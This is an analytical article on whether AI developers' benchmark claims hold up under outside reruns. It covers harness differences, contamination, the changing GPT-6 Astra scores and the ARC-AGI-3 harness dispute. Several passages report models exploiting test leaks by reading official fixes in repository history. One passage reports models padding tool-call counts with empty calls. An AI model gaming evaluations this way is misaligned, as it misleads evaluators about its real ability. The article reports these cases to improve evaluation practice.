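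Out of 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark, 98.2% had results from a single party, usually someone other than the model's developer. Developer-only reporting was most common for agentic benchmarks, where a model carries out a task in many steps, at 15.1% of pairs. It was 12.5% for general benchmarks and 0.8% for safety benchmarks. Only 180 pairs, or about one in 277, had results from both the developer and an outsider, so the two can be compared only for those pairs. When different parties do report on the same test, their scores sometimes differ.

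The collection isn't a random sample. Reuel and colleagues note that it over-represents very large models and tests in English. A pair also counts as single-party if its second score is in a document that nobody has added to the collection, so the true share with a second source is probably higher than 1.8%. The agentic figure is still a concern, because companies increasingly sell their models as agents and the harness can change scores most on agentic tests.

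The same study checked whether published results included enough detail for someone to repeat the test. Its standard was undemanding, requiring only two settings for an ordinary benchmark: the maximum answer length and the "temperature", which controls how random the model's word choice is. Agentic results also needed information about the harness, the plan for the test and its limits. Of 50,461 results, counted separately for each scoring measure, 96.5% lacked at least one required item. None of the agentic results included the plan or the limits. For the 180 pairs with results from both developers and outsiders, the outsiders' entries had 16.6% of the basic settings filled in, and the developers' entries had none.

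That zero probably overstates the difference. Testing software records its settings automatically, so an outsider's results may enter the collection with those settings included, while a number from a launch post is entered without any footnote that accompanied it. The GPT-6 Astra post, for example, prints the full text of an extra instruction given to the model on FrontierCode. Anyone repeating the test would want that text, but it wouldn't count towards either of the two basic settings.

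Still, developers leave out important things. The same post says its scores are "the maximum at any effort", but its tables don't show which effort level produced each score. Someone repeating one of the tests would have to try every level and pay for each. Picking the best of several levels also raises the score slightly by chance, just as picking the best of several model variants does.

### Open-weight models at release

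Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, checked 40 technical reports for open-weight models and found that only eight included any third-party evaluation, even though anyone with the hardware can test these models. The criterion was lenient, and Mistral's report on its 7B model met it by mentioning that "independent human evaluation was conducted".

Türkoğlu drew the 40 reports at random, with a quota for each period, from 64 eligible ones. All 64 were linked in the documentation of a widely used software library from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Two AI models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, read every report and had to give a quotation for each answer. A program checked that the quotations were real, and a third model, from xAI, settled disagreements. No person has yet checked the answers. On whether a report included third-party evaluation, the first two models agreed 93%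 of the time. The sample leaves out models whose documentation links to no paper, so it may make developers' reporting look better than it is.

In eight of the 40 reports, the developer reran the competing models under a single set-up, as Mistral did. In 22, the developer copied some or all of the competitors' scores from other reports. The remaining ten showed neither a complete rerun nor any copying. Copying takes little effort, and it is sometimes unavoidable because a developer can't always run another company's model. But it can produce the kind of mixed table that Marie complained about.

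In Türkoğlu's results, rerunning all competitors was more common in recent reports (four of the 12 from 2025 and 2026) than in earlier ones (four of 28). Third-party evaluation was not more common, appearing in two of the 12 recent reports and six of the 28 earlier ones. These numbers are so small that a few reports could change either comparison.

Developers usually publish a technical report with the model, before most outsiders have had a chance to test it. The low number therefore mainly reflects launch day, and doesn't conflict with the large number of outside results that Reuel, Chim and colleagues found. It matters because on launch day the press covers the model and many people first decide whether it is worth trying.

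### Results that go missing

Developers also choose which subjects to report on. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 sources that appeared after release, most of them by third parties. It looked for seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data. For each subject, a report scored 0 if it had nothing, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result and 3 for a result with enough detail to interpret it. Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64.

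Much of that gap comes from how the researchers found their sources. They searched for outside papers by subject, so a paper on bias was included because it evaluated bias, and was very unlikely to score 0 for it. They included developers' reports regardless of what they covered. The comparison is good evidence that developers say little about these subjects, but weaker evidence that outsiders would do the same task better.

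Comparing developers with their own past avoids this problem, and it shows that many companies stopped reporting information they had been able to report before. Meta reported detailed bias results for its early OPT and Llama models but mentioned bias only vaguely for its most recent release. Reporting on environmental impact fell sharply across the field after the third quarter of 2023.

The researchers also interviewed ten people who worked for developers, some of whom explained why results go unreported. One, at a for-profit company, said that firms don't want to look bad on the environment, "so they just don't report anything". Another said that bias wasn't a priority in the current political climate and was "something we downplay". The same person said that evaluations often run only if they help product adoption, affect business metrics or are required by regulation. Others blamed a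 lack of staff or of good tests. That is a fair excuse for privacy but a poor one for energy use, which companies had reported before.

The ten interviews show that people inside these companies sometimes see not reporting as a choice made for the company's benefit, but they are too few to show how common each motive is. Outsiders can fill some of the gaps by running their own tests for bias or harmful content, but only the developer knows whom it hired to work on the data and on what terms. Only 8% of the developers' reports mentioned this labour.

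## Do outsiders get the same scores on the same tests?

Outsiders get nearly the same scores on at least one well-known test, GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 difficult science questions. Epoch AI compared the scores published by eight developers with the results of its own runs, using the best model it had already tested from each developer. None of the published scores differed significantly from Epoch AI's.

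| Model | Developer | Published score (%) | Rerun (%) | Standard error of rerun | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | +1.6 |
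| Qwen 3 | Alibaba | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | Mistral | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −2.7 |

Any one of these comparisons could miss several points of inflation. Epoch AI divided each gap by the standard error of its own score and called the gap significant if the result was beyond 1.96 in either direction. With a typical standard error of 2.7 points, a gap has to be larger than about 5.3 points to count. If a developer had inflated its score by exactly that much, the gap would be significant only half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink it as to widen it.

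Pooling the eight gaps gives a much sharper answer. They add up to 5.3 points, so the average is about +0.7. The standard error of that average comes from squaring the eight standard errors, adding them up, taking the square root and dividing by eight:

√(2.2² + 3.2² + 3.2² + 2.8² + 2.0² + 2.6² + 2.7² + 2.7²) / 8 = √58.5 / 8 ≈ 1.0

The 95% interval runs from about −1.2 to +2.5 points. Developers' scores on this test are therefore very unlikely to be inflated by an average of 5 points, though a point or two is possible.

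One of the eight scores doesn't really belong in the calculation, because Mistral had not published a GPQA-Diamond result and Epoch AI instead used a score from an outside tester that Mistral had endorsed. Without that score, the average rises to +1.1, again with a standard error of about 1.0, and the upper end of the interval is still well below 5.

These standard errors are probably too large for comparing two scores on the same test. For a model that gets 73% of 198 questions right, the textbook formula gives an error of √(0.73 × 0.27 / 198), or 3.2 points, which is the figure in the table for Opus 4.1. Much of that error comes from the luck of which questions ended up in the test, and this part should cancel because the developer and the outsider used the same questions. It does seem to cancel, since the gaps without Mistral have a standard deviation of only 1.0 point. With that spread,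 the average gap of +1.1 points has a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 2.1, which would make it a small but real lead for the developers. Six of the seven models got higher scores from their developers than from Epoch AI. Seven models are too few to be sure, but any inflation on this test seems to be around one point.

### A much larger average gap

Sam Donahue, a fellow of SPAR, a research programme on AI safety and governance, collected 194 cases in which a developer and an outsider had each published a score for the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average (Donahue, *About This Project*, 2026), and SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) gives a 95% interval of 3.51 to 6.55. Donahue was trying to measure how far Chinese models are behind American ones, and needed to know whether either country's developers overstate their results.

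SPAR's *How We Built This* explains that Donahue combined existing scores rather than running benchmarks himself. He used 5,031 scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis, 2,315 from LLM Stats, which collects self-reported scores, and 353 from Epoch AI's database. About half of the Epoch AI scores were developers' own. Because the sources use different names for the same things, an AI model sorted the names into groups. If its confidence in a match was below 85%, it repeated the matching three times at increasingly random settings, and the match was kept if all three attempts agreed. Each pair of scores then received a grade for whether the model tested, the version of the test and the testing method were the same.

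Half the interval's width is 1.52, which implies a standard error of about 0.78 for the average gap. Multiplying that by the square root of 194 gives a standard deviation of nearly 11 points for the individual gaps, so the developers can't all have been adding about 5 points. Many pairs must have had gaps close to zero or below it, and SPAR notes that the distribution has a long tail of large positive gaps. If four pairs in five agreed exactly and the developer's score was 25 points higher in the fifth, the average gap would be 5 points and the standard deviation 10, close to what Donahue found. A minority of badly matched pairs could therefore produce his result without any general habit of exaggeration. The median gap would help to distinguish this from a general habit, because in the example it would be zero.

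SPAR gives the example of MiMo-V2-Flash, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, which scored 83.7% on GPQA-Diamond according to its developer and 83.5% according to Artificial Analysis. SPAR calls this gap of 0.2 points "typical of the overall mean", but the gap and the mean differ by a factor of 25. The gap could well be typical of individual pairs of scores, though, and it is in line with Epoch AI's results on the same test.

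Another reason for caution is that the study's two pages give different counts. SPAR lists 447 models and 291 benchmarks, while Donahue lists 449 models and 350 benchmarks, and elsewhere on the same page refers to "400+" benchmarks. Both pages give the same number of pairs and the same average gap, so the differences may come from successive updates of the data. More seriously, only 15 benchmarks had enough scores of both kinds. If many of the 194 gaps come from the same few tests or models, they aren't independent, and an interval that treats them as independent is too narrow.

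SPAR also reports an audit of the project's methods, which found 27 problems. The serious ones include rough rules for converting scores to a common scale, arbitrary cut-offs for outliers and a bias towards the "reasoning" versions of models. This bias could push the average either way. A developer appears to have exaggerated if its score is for the reasoning version and the outsider's is for the ordinary one, and to have understated its results if the versions are reversed. These problems make 5.0 a rough estimate of a mix of inflation and bad matching.

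### Seven per cent or half

Reuel and colleagues measured how often parties disagree about a score in a large collection of published results. They count a disagreement when scores differ by more than 5% of the scale, or 5 points on a percentage scale. Their two figures seem to contradict each other. They find disagreements in 7.2% of the model-and-benchmark pairs with several reporting parties, but in 94 of 181 "metric groups" (51.9%).

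The first count starts from every pair with results from more than one party, which is 1.8% of 49,865, or about 900 pairs, and 7.2% of those is about 65. Two parties can report on the same benchmark without giving comparable scores, for example if one gives the score for the algebra questions and the other gives the score for the whole test. The second count includes only groups of scores from different organisations for the same model, on the same part of a benchmark, using the same measure. One pair can contain several such groups, so about 65 pairs can contain 94 disagreements.

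The 181 groups cover at most 181 of the 900 pairs, so at least 700 pairs had nothing to compare, yet the first count includes them as agreements. Dividing the 65 pairs by 181 instead of 900 shows that parties disagreed on at least 36% of the pairs that could be compared. The higher figure is therefore a better measure of how often two organisations disagree when they report the same thing.

It is a poor guide to whether developers exaggerate, however, because it doesn't show whose score is higher and it includes disagreements between outsiders. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, the collection lists scores for Llama 3.2 of 20.9% from Hugging Face and 61.8% from Arcadia Impact, neither of which made the model. They may not have tested the same model, because Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes. GPT-5's scores on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, range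 from 84.7% on LLM Stats to 98.9% from Artificial Analysis. Donahue took developers' self-reported scores from LLM Stats, so a pair like this would count as a developer *understating* its result by 14 points.

Both examples could be matching errors. Reuel and colleagues checked samples of 200 model names and 200 benchmark names by hand and found that their software had identified 98.3% of the models correctly but only 77.4% of the benchmarks. They acknowledge that merging two different tests under one name would create false disagreements. Splitting one test into two would hide real disagreements. Their fixed threshold also makes no allowance for chance, which matters on a test as short as GPQA-Diamond.

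### Where the gaps come from

The results may differ because of the type of benchmark. GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test, so two testers can do little differently. The harness matters much more on agentic tests, so developers' scores are probably harder to match.

Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), who work at the cloud company AWS, tested this on four agentic coding benchmarks in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*. They wrote a single harness and ran each model five times on each benchmark they tried it on, for a total of about 154,000 attempts. They could compare their score with a published one for 66 combinations of model and benchmark. The published score fell inside the 95% interval around theirs in 44 cases, below it in 17 and above it in five. The appendix gives every score, so readers can average the gaps by benchmark.

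| Benchmark | Published scores compared | Inside the rerun's interval | Rerun higher | Rerun lower | Average gap, published minus rerun (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 20 | 17 | 2 | 1 | +0.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 14 | 5 | 5 | 4 | −1.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 0 | −2.9 |
| DeepSWE | 17 | 12 | 5 | 0 | −2.0 |
| All | 66 | 44 | 17 | 5 | −1.4 |

(Six of the published DeepSWE scores come from DataCurve, which built the benchmark, rather than from the models' developers. Leaving them out barely changes the overall average.)

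On these agentic tests, the developers' scores were, if anything, too low. Google reported 47.6% for Gemini 3 Flash on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and the AWS team got 63.6%. Outsiders can match developers on hard agentic tests if their harness is good enough, so the type of benchmark can't fully explain Donahue's 5 points.

Gupta and colleagues had to work to make their harness good enough. They found that Claude models did better when told to aim for a large number of tool calls, such as 50 or more. Gemini and Grok models often padded the count with empty calls under the same instruction, so the team gave them a vaguer one, to use tools as much as possible. One Grok model confused line numbers with the contents of the file, so the team turned the numbers off. None of these changes was specific to a benchmark, but the researchers knew the published scores and set out to match them, which gave them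 more reason to improve the harness when they fell short than after they had reached the target. Their results are therefore good evidence that the published scores are achievable, but they don't show what an outsider would get at the first attempt.

An outsider's first attempt to reproduce a developer's score can fall far short. OpenAI reported that its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified, but the same model scored 26% on the benchmark's public leaderboard. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) reports that, in the logs, the model tried 860 times to edit files with "apply_patch", a tool the leaderboard's harness didn't provide. OpenAI had trained the gpt-oss models to use particular tools and its own message format, but had not said which tools it used for its published scores.

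To work out the tools, Mavrin gave the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, hundreds of prompts with no tools defined and recorded which ones it tried to use anyway. He then wrote a harness with those tools and the model's own message format. With this harness, the model solved 60.4% of SWE-bench Verified at high reasoning effort, compared with OpenAI's 60.7%, and 53.3% at medium effort, compared with 53.2%. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, it scored 91.7%, compared with a published 90.4%. At high effort, Mavrin repeated any attempt that ran out of room for text until the model finished, which favored the model slightly. He didn't do this at medium effort, where the scores also matched.

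Mavrin also attributed the larger model's 36-point gap to the harness, although he hadn't run that model. Gupta and colleagues ran it and got 64.6%, so he was almost certainly right. In a comparison that matched only the names of the model and the test, the leaderboard's 26% would have made OpenAI's score look hugely inflated. Among 194 pairs, 27 gaps of that size would be enough to produce Donahue's entire average, though his rule for outliers would probably catch some of them.

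Smaller differences in the rules can have the same effect. Terminal-Bench 2.0 limits the time and memory for each task, and Gupta and colleagues found that removing the limits raised scores by about 5 to 10 points. Alibaba published its Qwen models' scores without the limits, while the other developers in the study kept them. An ordinary rerun, with the limits in place, would therefore score about 5 to 10 points below Alibaba's figures even if Alibaba had reported them accurately. Meta's LLaMA 65B also has two different scores on MMLU, an older multiple-choice test: 63.7% and 48.8%. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) attribute the difference to the harness in *Every Eval Ever*.

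Outsiders also make plain mistakes, and most of these lower the score. Many evaluators test open-weight models through a hosting company instead of running the models themselves. When Epoch AI tried several such companies on GPQA-Diamond, some returned errors because of heavy traffic, some cut answers short, and some allowed the model less text than they advertised. One ignored the setting for reasoning effort, so low, medium and high all gave the same result. Epoch AI counted requests that still failed after three retries as wrong answers. The problems were worse for newer models, which evaluators are in the greatest hurry to test. Failed requests can lower a score but can't raise it, so errors like these make honest developers look as if they had exaggerated.

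Outsiders' reruns can also be biased towards agreeing with the developer. Epoch AI says that evaluators have to experiment with hosting companies and try to "replicate known scores" before they can trust their set-up. This is sensible, since a score far below the published one is often a sign of a fault. But it means that some reruns meant to check the developer's results were themselves checked against those results. An evaluator who investigates every low result and accepts every matching one will tend to confirm whatever the developer published.

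Finally, nobody has rerun a random sample of published scores. Epoch AI picked the strongest model from each of eight well-known companies, whose flagship models many people test. Donahue could use only models for which his sources gave both the developer's score and an outsider's. Neither study includes small companies whose models no one reruns, and those companies have less reason to worry that a false score will be exposed. Outsiders also mostly rerun popular public benchmarks, where a false score is easiest to catch, so the good agreement on those is no guide to the dozens of benchmarks that appear in a single launch post.

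The gap seems to depend mostly on how closely the outsider copies the developer's set-up. With a simple test or a carefully fitted harness, the developer's average score is higher by about a point or less, and sometimes the outsider's is higher. When someone collects scores from different places and matches them by name, the gap grows to about 5 points. Most of Donahue's gap is therefore probably due to differences in set-up and to bad matches. Developers' scores could still be inflated in the milder way that the study of embedding models found, because an outsider who copies the developer's favourite instruction will reproduce the inflated score.

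### American and Chinese developers

Chinese developers have no worse a record than American ones in these studies, although the evidence is thin. Donahue compared the gaps for the two groups and found no significant difference. SPAR gives a p-value of 0.29 for the comparison, meaning that a difference at least as large would appear 29% of the time if the groups were alike. Donahue gives 0.13. Both values are well above the usual threshold of 0.05, but that doesn't show that the groups are equal. Donahue's gaps vary so much that, even if the 194 pairs were split equally between the groups, the comparison could reliably detect only a difference of more than about 3 points.

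In Epoch AI's comparison, the two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba, reported more accurate scores than the five American companies. Their gaps average +0.1, compared with +1.6 for the American companies. This difference means very little because the comparison includes only two Chinese models.

The AWS results look worse for China at first. Four of the five published scores that Gupta and colleagues couldn't reach were Alibaba's.

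| Developer | Published scores compared | Inside the rerun's interval | Rerun higher | Rerun lower | Average gap, published minus rerun (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 23 | 17 | 6 | 0 | −1.3 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 12 | 6 | 1 | −0.9 |
| Alibaba | 15 | 8 | 3 | 4 | −0.8 |
| Google | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 | −3.2 |
| Meta, Moonshot and xAI (one each) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −3.6 |

If the five shortfalls were spread at random among the 66 comparisons, four or more would involve Chinese models only about 1% of the time. But the four that do are all from Alibaba, and three of them are on one benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. They are also small, between 2.0 and 3.8 points. On the same benchmark, Alibaba published a score for another of its models, Qwen3-Coder Next, that was 13 points below the rerun, which a company trying to exaggerate would be unlikely to do. Moonshot, the other Chinese company in the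 study, also published a score below the rerun, reporting 67.5% for Kimi K3 on DeepSWE where the AWS team got 77.0%. A harness that suits some Qwen models better than others would explain this pattern more easily than dishonesty would.

### What a matching score leaves open

Even a perfect match is compatible with a score that badly overstates what the model can do. Let *a* be the score the model would get from skill alone, and *c* the extra points it gets from contamination. Let *h* be the effect of the set-up and *e* the effect of chance. The developer's score *D* and the outsider's score *O* are then:

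*D* = *a* + *c* + *h*₁ + *e*₁

*O* = *a* + *c* + *h*₂ + *e*₂

Subtracting one from the other gives:

*D* − *O* = (*h*₁ − *h*₂) + (*e*₁ − *e*₂)

The term *c* disappears from this comparison because the outsider asks the same model the same questions. If the model memorised an answer in training, it will reproduce that answer for the outsider too. SPAR accordingly lists training on benchmark data among the things Donahue's method can't detect. The GPQA-Diamond questions have been public since 2023, and Epoch AI's comparison shows only that companies report their scores on those questions fairly accurately. It doesn't show how the models would do on new questions of the same difficulty.

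Faults in the test also cancel out when a developer's score is compared with an outsider's, because they affect both. On SWE-bench Verified, Gupta and colleagues found tasks where correct solutions fail, which lowers both scores. Cursor found that models can look up the official fix on SWE-bench Pro, which raises both. When the AWS team removed the later history from each project, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 57.5% to 50.6%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 3.7 points and GPT-5.4 lost 3.3. Most other models' scores hardly changed, because those models rarely looked at the history. When the researchers told two Qwen models to inspect the history, the models scored 17 and 21 points higher than they did without it.

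Anthropic's published score for Opus 4.6 on this benchmark, 53.4%, lies between the AWS team's two results. The rerun score was therefore higher or lower than Anthropic's depending on whether the AWS team had repaired the test. Gupta and colleagues recommend using the repaired version for comparisons, or at least reporting how much each model used the leak.

The same fault may help explain why two outsiders got very different results for a later model, Claude Opus 4.8. The AWS team scored it at 68.5% on the unrepaired benchmark, while Cursor scored it at 87.1%. When Cursor blocked access to the answers, the score fell to 73.0%.

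Blocking access doesn't stop a model from using answers it learned in training. To detect this, someone has to write new questions, as OpenAI did for ExploitBench, and measure their difficulty independently, for example by comparing people's scores on the old and new versions.

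## When the tested system or set-up is not what users get

A developer can publish an accurate score for a system that nobody can buy. The best-known case is o3, a reasoning model OpenAI announced in December 2024 and released in April 2025.

### Two models called o3

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said on a livestream in December that o3 could score over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which the next-best model had scored 2%. He said this was with "aggressive test-time compute settings", which let the model use a lot of computation on each problem. Epoch AI, which built FrontierMath with funding from OpenAI, tested the released model and got about 10%, a result it published on 18 April (Crouse 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

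Epoch AI suggested that the 15-point gap might have arisen because OpenAI used a better harness, more computation or a different set of problems. BusinessGhana quotes Epoch AI as saying that one set had 180 problems from November 2024 and the other had 290 from February 2025. If the newer set contains the older one, the choice of problems can't explain the whole gap. The released model's 10% score on the newer set means it solved 29 problems, and even if all 29 were among the original 180, it would have scored only 16% on those. Chance can't explain the gap either, because the standard error of the difference is about 4 points.

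ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives better evidence about the cause. ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs a series of reasoning tests called ARC-AGI, tried both the December preview and the released model on the first of these tests, a set of visual puzzles. The preview scored 76% with limited computation and 88% without the limit. The released model scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At high effort it answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles, so ARC Prize kept that result off its leaderboard.

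OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the preview, tuned for chat and other products, and that customers couldn't get as much computation as the preview had used. It also said that the preview had been trained on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. Some of the drop on the puzzles may therefore be due to training data, an explanation that wouldn't apply to FrontierMath.

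OpenAI was fairly open about the change. Wenda Zhou, a member of its technical staff, said on a livestream around the time of the release that the new version was "more optimized for real-world use cases" and for speed, and might score differently on benchmarks. So the gap arose mainly from the choice of which model to test and how much computation it could use. Chen's figure was probably accurate, but OpenAI then sold a weaker system under the same name.

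### Llama 4 and IQuest-Coder

Meta faced a similar dispute that spring over Llama 4. It had promoted a score from the voting site Chatbot Arena that was earned by a chat-tuned variant developers couldn't get. Meta acknowledged the difference but denied that it had artificially boosted its results. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted the company had "fudged" the results.

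Nobody disputes that the version of Llama 4 tested on Arena differed from the one Meta released, though one word from a former executive doesn't establish what Meta's staff intended. The substitution matters more on Arena than it would on a mathematics test, because voters may prefer a friendlier or longer answer that is no more correct. Tuning a model for conversation can raise its Arena score without making it better at coding, and developers who downloaded Llama 4 didn't get the version tuned for conversation.

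The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that IQuest-Coder, a model with 40 billion parameters, beat much larger competitors on SWE-bench. A developer who posts as Xeophon then found that the model had read the existing fixes, because the test environment had apparently been set up wrongly and contained each project's complete history, including changes from after the bug report.

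Cursor found the same kind of leak on SWE-bench Pro. When a programmer has a new bug, there is no existing fix for the model to find. The Decoder's account doesn't show that the developer knew about the leak. But the model was so much smaller than the ones it beat that the result needed checking, and the result spread widely for several days before the explanation followed.

### The changing scores of GPT-6 Astra

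Developers' benchmark scores can change on the day they are published, as they did in OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI published the post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on 3 September 2026, withdrew it, and republished it later that afternoon with different numbers. It first told Forlini that its publishing software had a bug, then that there had been an internet outage, and finally that it couldn't disclose the reason but that it was unrelated to the benchmark scores.

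Forlini compared archived copies of the post and found that some scores changed again the next day. The last column of this table comes from a later copy of OpenAI's post.

| Test | Model | First score (%) | Changed to (%) | Later copy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house hallucination test (lower is better) | GPT-6 Astra | 4.2 | 2 | 4.2 |
| In-house hallucination test (lower is better) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2 | 9.4 | 12.2 |
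| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8 | 78, then 83 | 87.8 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83 | 80.5 | 83 |
| OpenAI's version of ExploitBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5 | 11.5 | 5.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | GPT-6 Astra | 57.7 | 57.9 | 57.9 |
| HealthBench Professional | Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6 | 58.1 | 58.1 |
| HealthBench Professional | Claude Opus 5 | 54.5 | 56.4 | 56.4 |

On launch evening, the post listed a hallucination rate (how often the model makes things up) of less than half the original figure. It also put Astra almost 20 points ahead of Fable 5.1 in mathematics, up from 10 in the first version. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* concluded that the pattern "runs mostly one way".

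That describes launch evening reasonably well, but not the final post. All the large changes went back to their original values. Only three changes lasted. Two raised Anthropic's scores by more than a point, and the third raised Astra's by 0.2. If OpenAI was rerunning tests to find better numbers, it kept almost none of the better ones.

OpenAI said that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the exact version of the model, the scaffold and the run. It described the changes as fixes to make the numbers "our best estimate of available model performance". Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, also told Forlini he wasn't surprised, because the model, scaffold and runs are usually all still changing in the last days before a launch.

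Noise is a plausible explanation for the differences between the mathematics scores. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, this part of the benchmark has 43 problems, two of them public, so each problem is worth about 2.4 percentage points in a score on the 41 private ones. Fable 5.1's scores of 87.8%, 78% and 83% correspond to 36, 32 and 34 solved problems, and different runs or effort settings could easily produce that spread. For the older Claude Fable 5, the Japanese version of OpenAI's post gives 90.2% and the English version gives 87.8%, a difference of one problem. OpenAI usually takes its rivals' scores from public leaderboards, so it may not have run the models itself.

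Noise is harder to assess for the hallucination rate because OpenAI hasn't said how many questions the test has, as the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out to Forlini. With 100 questions, a rate of 4.2% has a standard error of 2 percentage points, so a drop to 2% could easily be chance. With 2,000 questions, the standard error is under half a point, and chance would almost never produce such a drop. Astra's and Sol's rates fell together, by 2.2 and 2.8 points, and then both returned to exactly their old values. That looks more like a change in the grader or the questions, later reversed, than chance.

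OpenAI has given two explanations of Sol's ExploitBench score that are hard to reconcile. It told Forlini that it might go back from 11.5% to 5.5% because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. That would mean 11.5% overstates what customers get. OpenAI did go back to 5.5%, but it now says in a footnote that the score is lower because of the benchmark's limit of 300 turns, which "real customers using max" wouldn't face. That would mean 5.5% understates what they get. The test has only 20 software flaws, so the difference between the scores is whether Sol can exploit one of them or two.

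Chen suggested that companies that revise a score should report what they changed about the test. The ExploitBench footnote does roughly that for one score, and similar notes for the other scores would have answered most of Forlini's questions.

### One model, two harnesses

The biggest gap in the Astra post is on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple two-dimensional games without instructions. The model has to work out the rules and goal by making moves. Its score depends on how many moves it needs compared with human players, who can solve every game.

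OpenAI had complained about this test five weeks earlier. Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8% in the official harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to figure out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed both settings to match ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, which keep the reasoning and summarise old messages instead of deleting them. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

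ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep the comparison fair, according to The Decoder. But when Astra came out, ARC Prize tested it with and without such settings. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness, in which the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The best score was 99.9% with the "Provider Adapter", which keeps the hidden reasoning and summarises long conversations. Astra scored higher in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none" (96.7%) than in the standard harness at maximum effort.

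OpenAI's table lists Astra's 99.9% in the same row as Sol's 7.8% and Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, which both come from the standard harness. OpenAI discloses in a footnote that Astra ran with two changed settings, but not that the other models ran without them. TNW admitted that its launch coverage had repeated the comparison with Sol without mentioning the harness.

In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, a gap of about 55 points. OpenAI also had a score of 38.3% for Sol with the new settings, about 62 points below Astra's 99.9%, although Sol was tested on the public games and Astra on games that ARC Prize keeps mostly private. Both comparisons show an enormous improvement, but comparing Astra's score with the new settings to Sol's score in the standard harness makes it look like 92 points.

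ARC Prize has since tested other companies' models both ways. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports most of the newer results.

| Model | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 | 37.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 | 29.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 | 47.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 | 16.5 |

The 97.7% for Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't name the harness. It is so far above the standard score that it almost certainly comes from the adapter. The same column lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6, so it mixes the two harnesses much as OpenAI's table does.

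Which model ranks first on ARC-AGI-3 depends on the harness. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the standard harness but trails it by 2 in the adapter. Each company can therefore truthfully claim the top score by citing the result from the harness in which its own model leads.

### When a special harness is fair

ARC Prize says in its testing policy that the two harnesses "answer different evaluation questions", which seems right. The standard harness shows how well models perform with the same minimal tools, while the adapter shows what a customer can get from a model with its developer's own features switched on. Epoch AI makes a similar distinction for coding tests. It says a standard scaffold is usually enough to compare models, but measuring what the best systems can do requires products such as Anthropic's Claude Code.

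OpenAI's harness for Astra looks like a fair way to measure what customers can get. TNW notes that any developer can use the same features, which OpenAI has documented. OpenAI says the features don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3, which is believable because remembering earlier reasoning helps with almost any long task. The run with the better result also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098.

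A score is much weaker evidence of a model's ability when someone has written the harness for that particular test. In an experiment with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known ARC-AGI-3 game with a hand-made harness, but 0% on an unfamiliar game, The Decoder reports. Most of the skill behind the first score came from the people who built the harness. Nvidia built a harness that took Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level, and testing it on games Nvidia's engineers had never seen would show whether it has the same weakness. Epoch AI warns more generally that fitting a harness to each model risks tuning the harness to the test.

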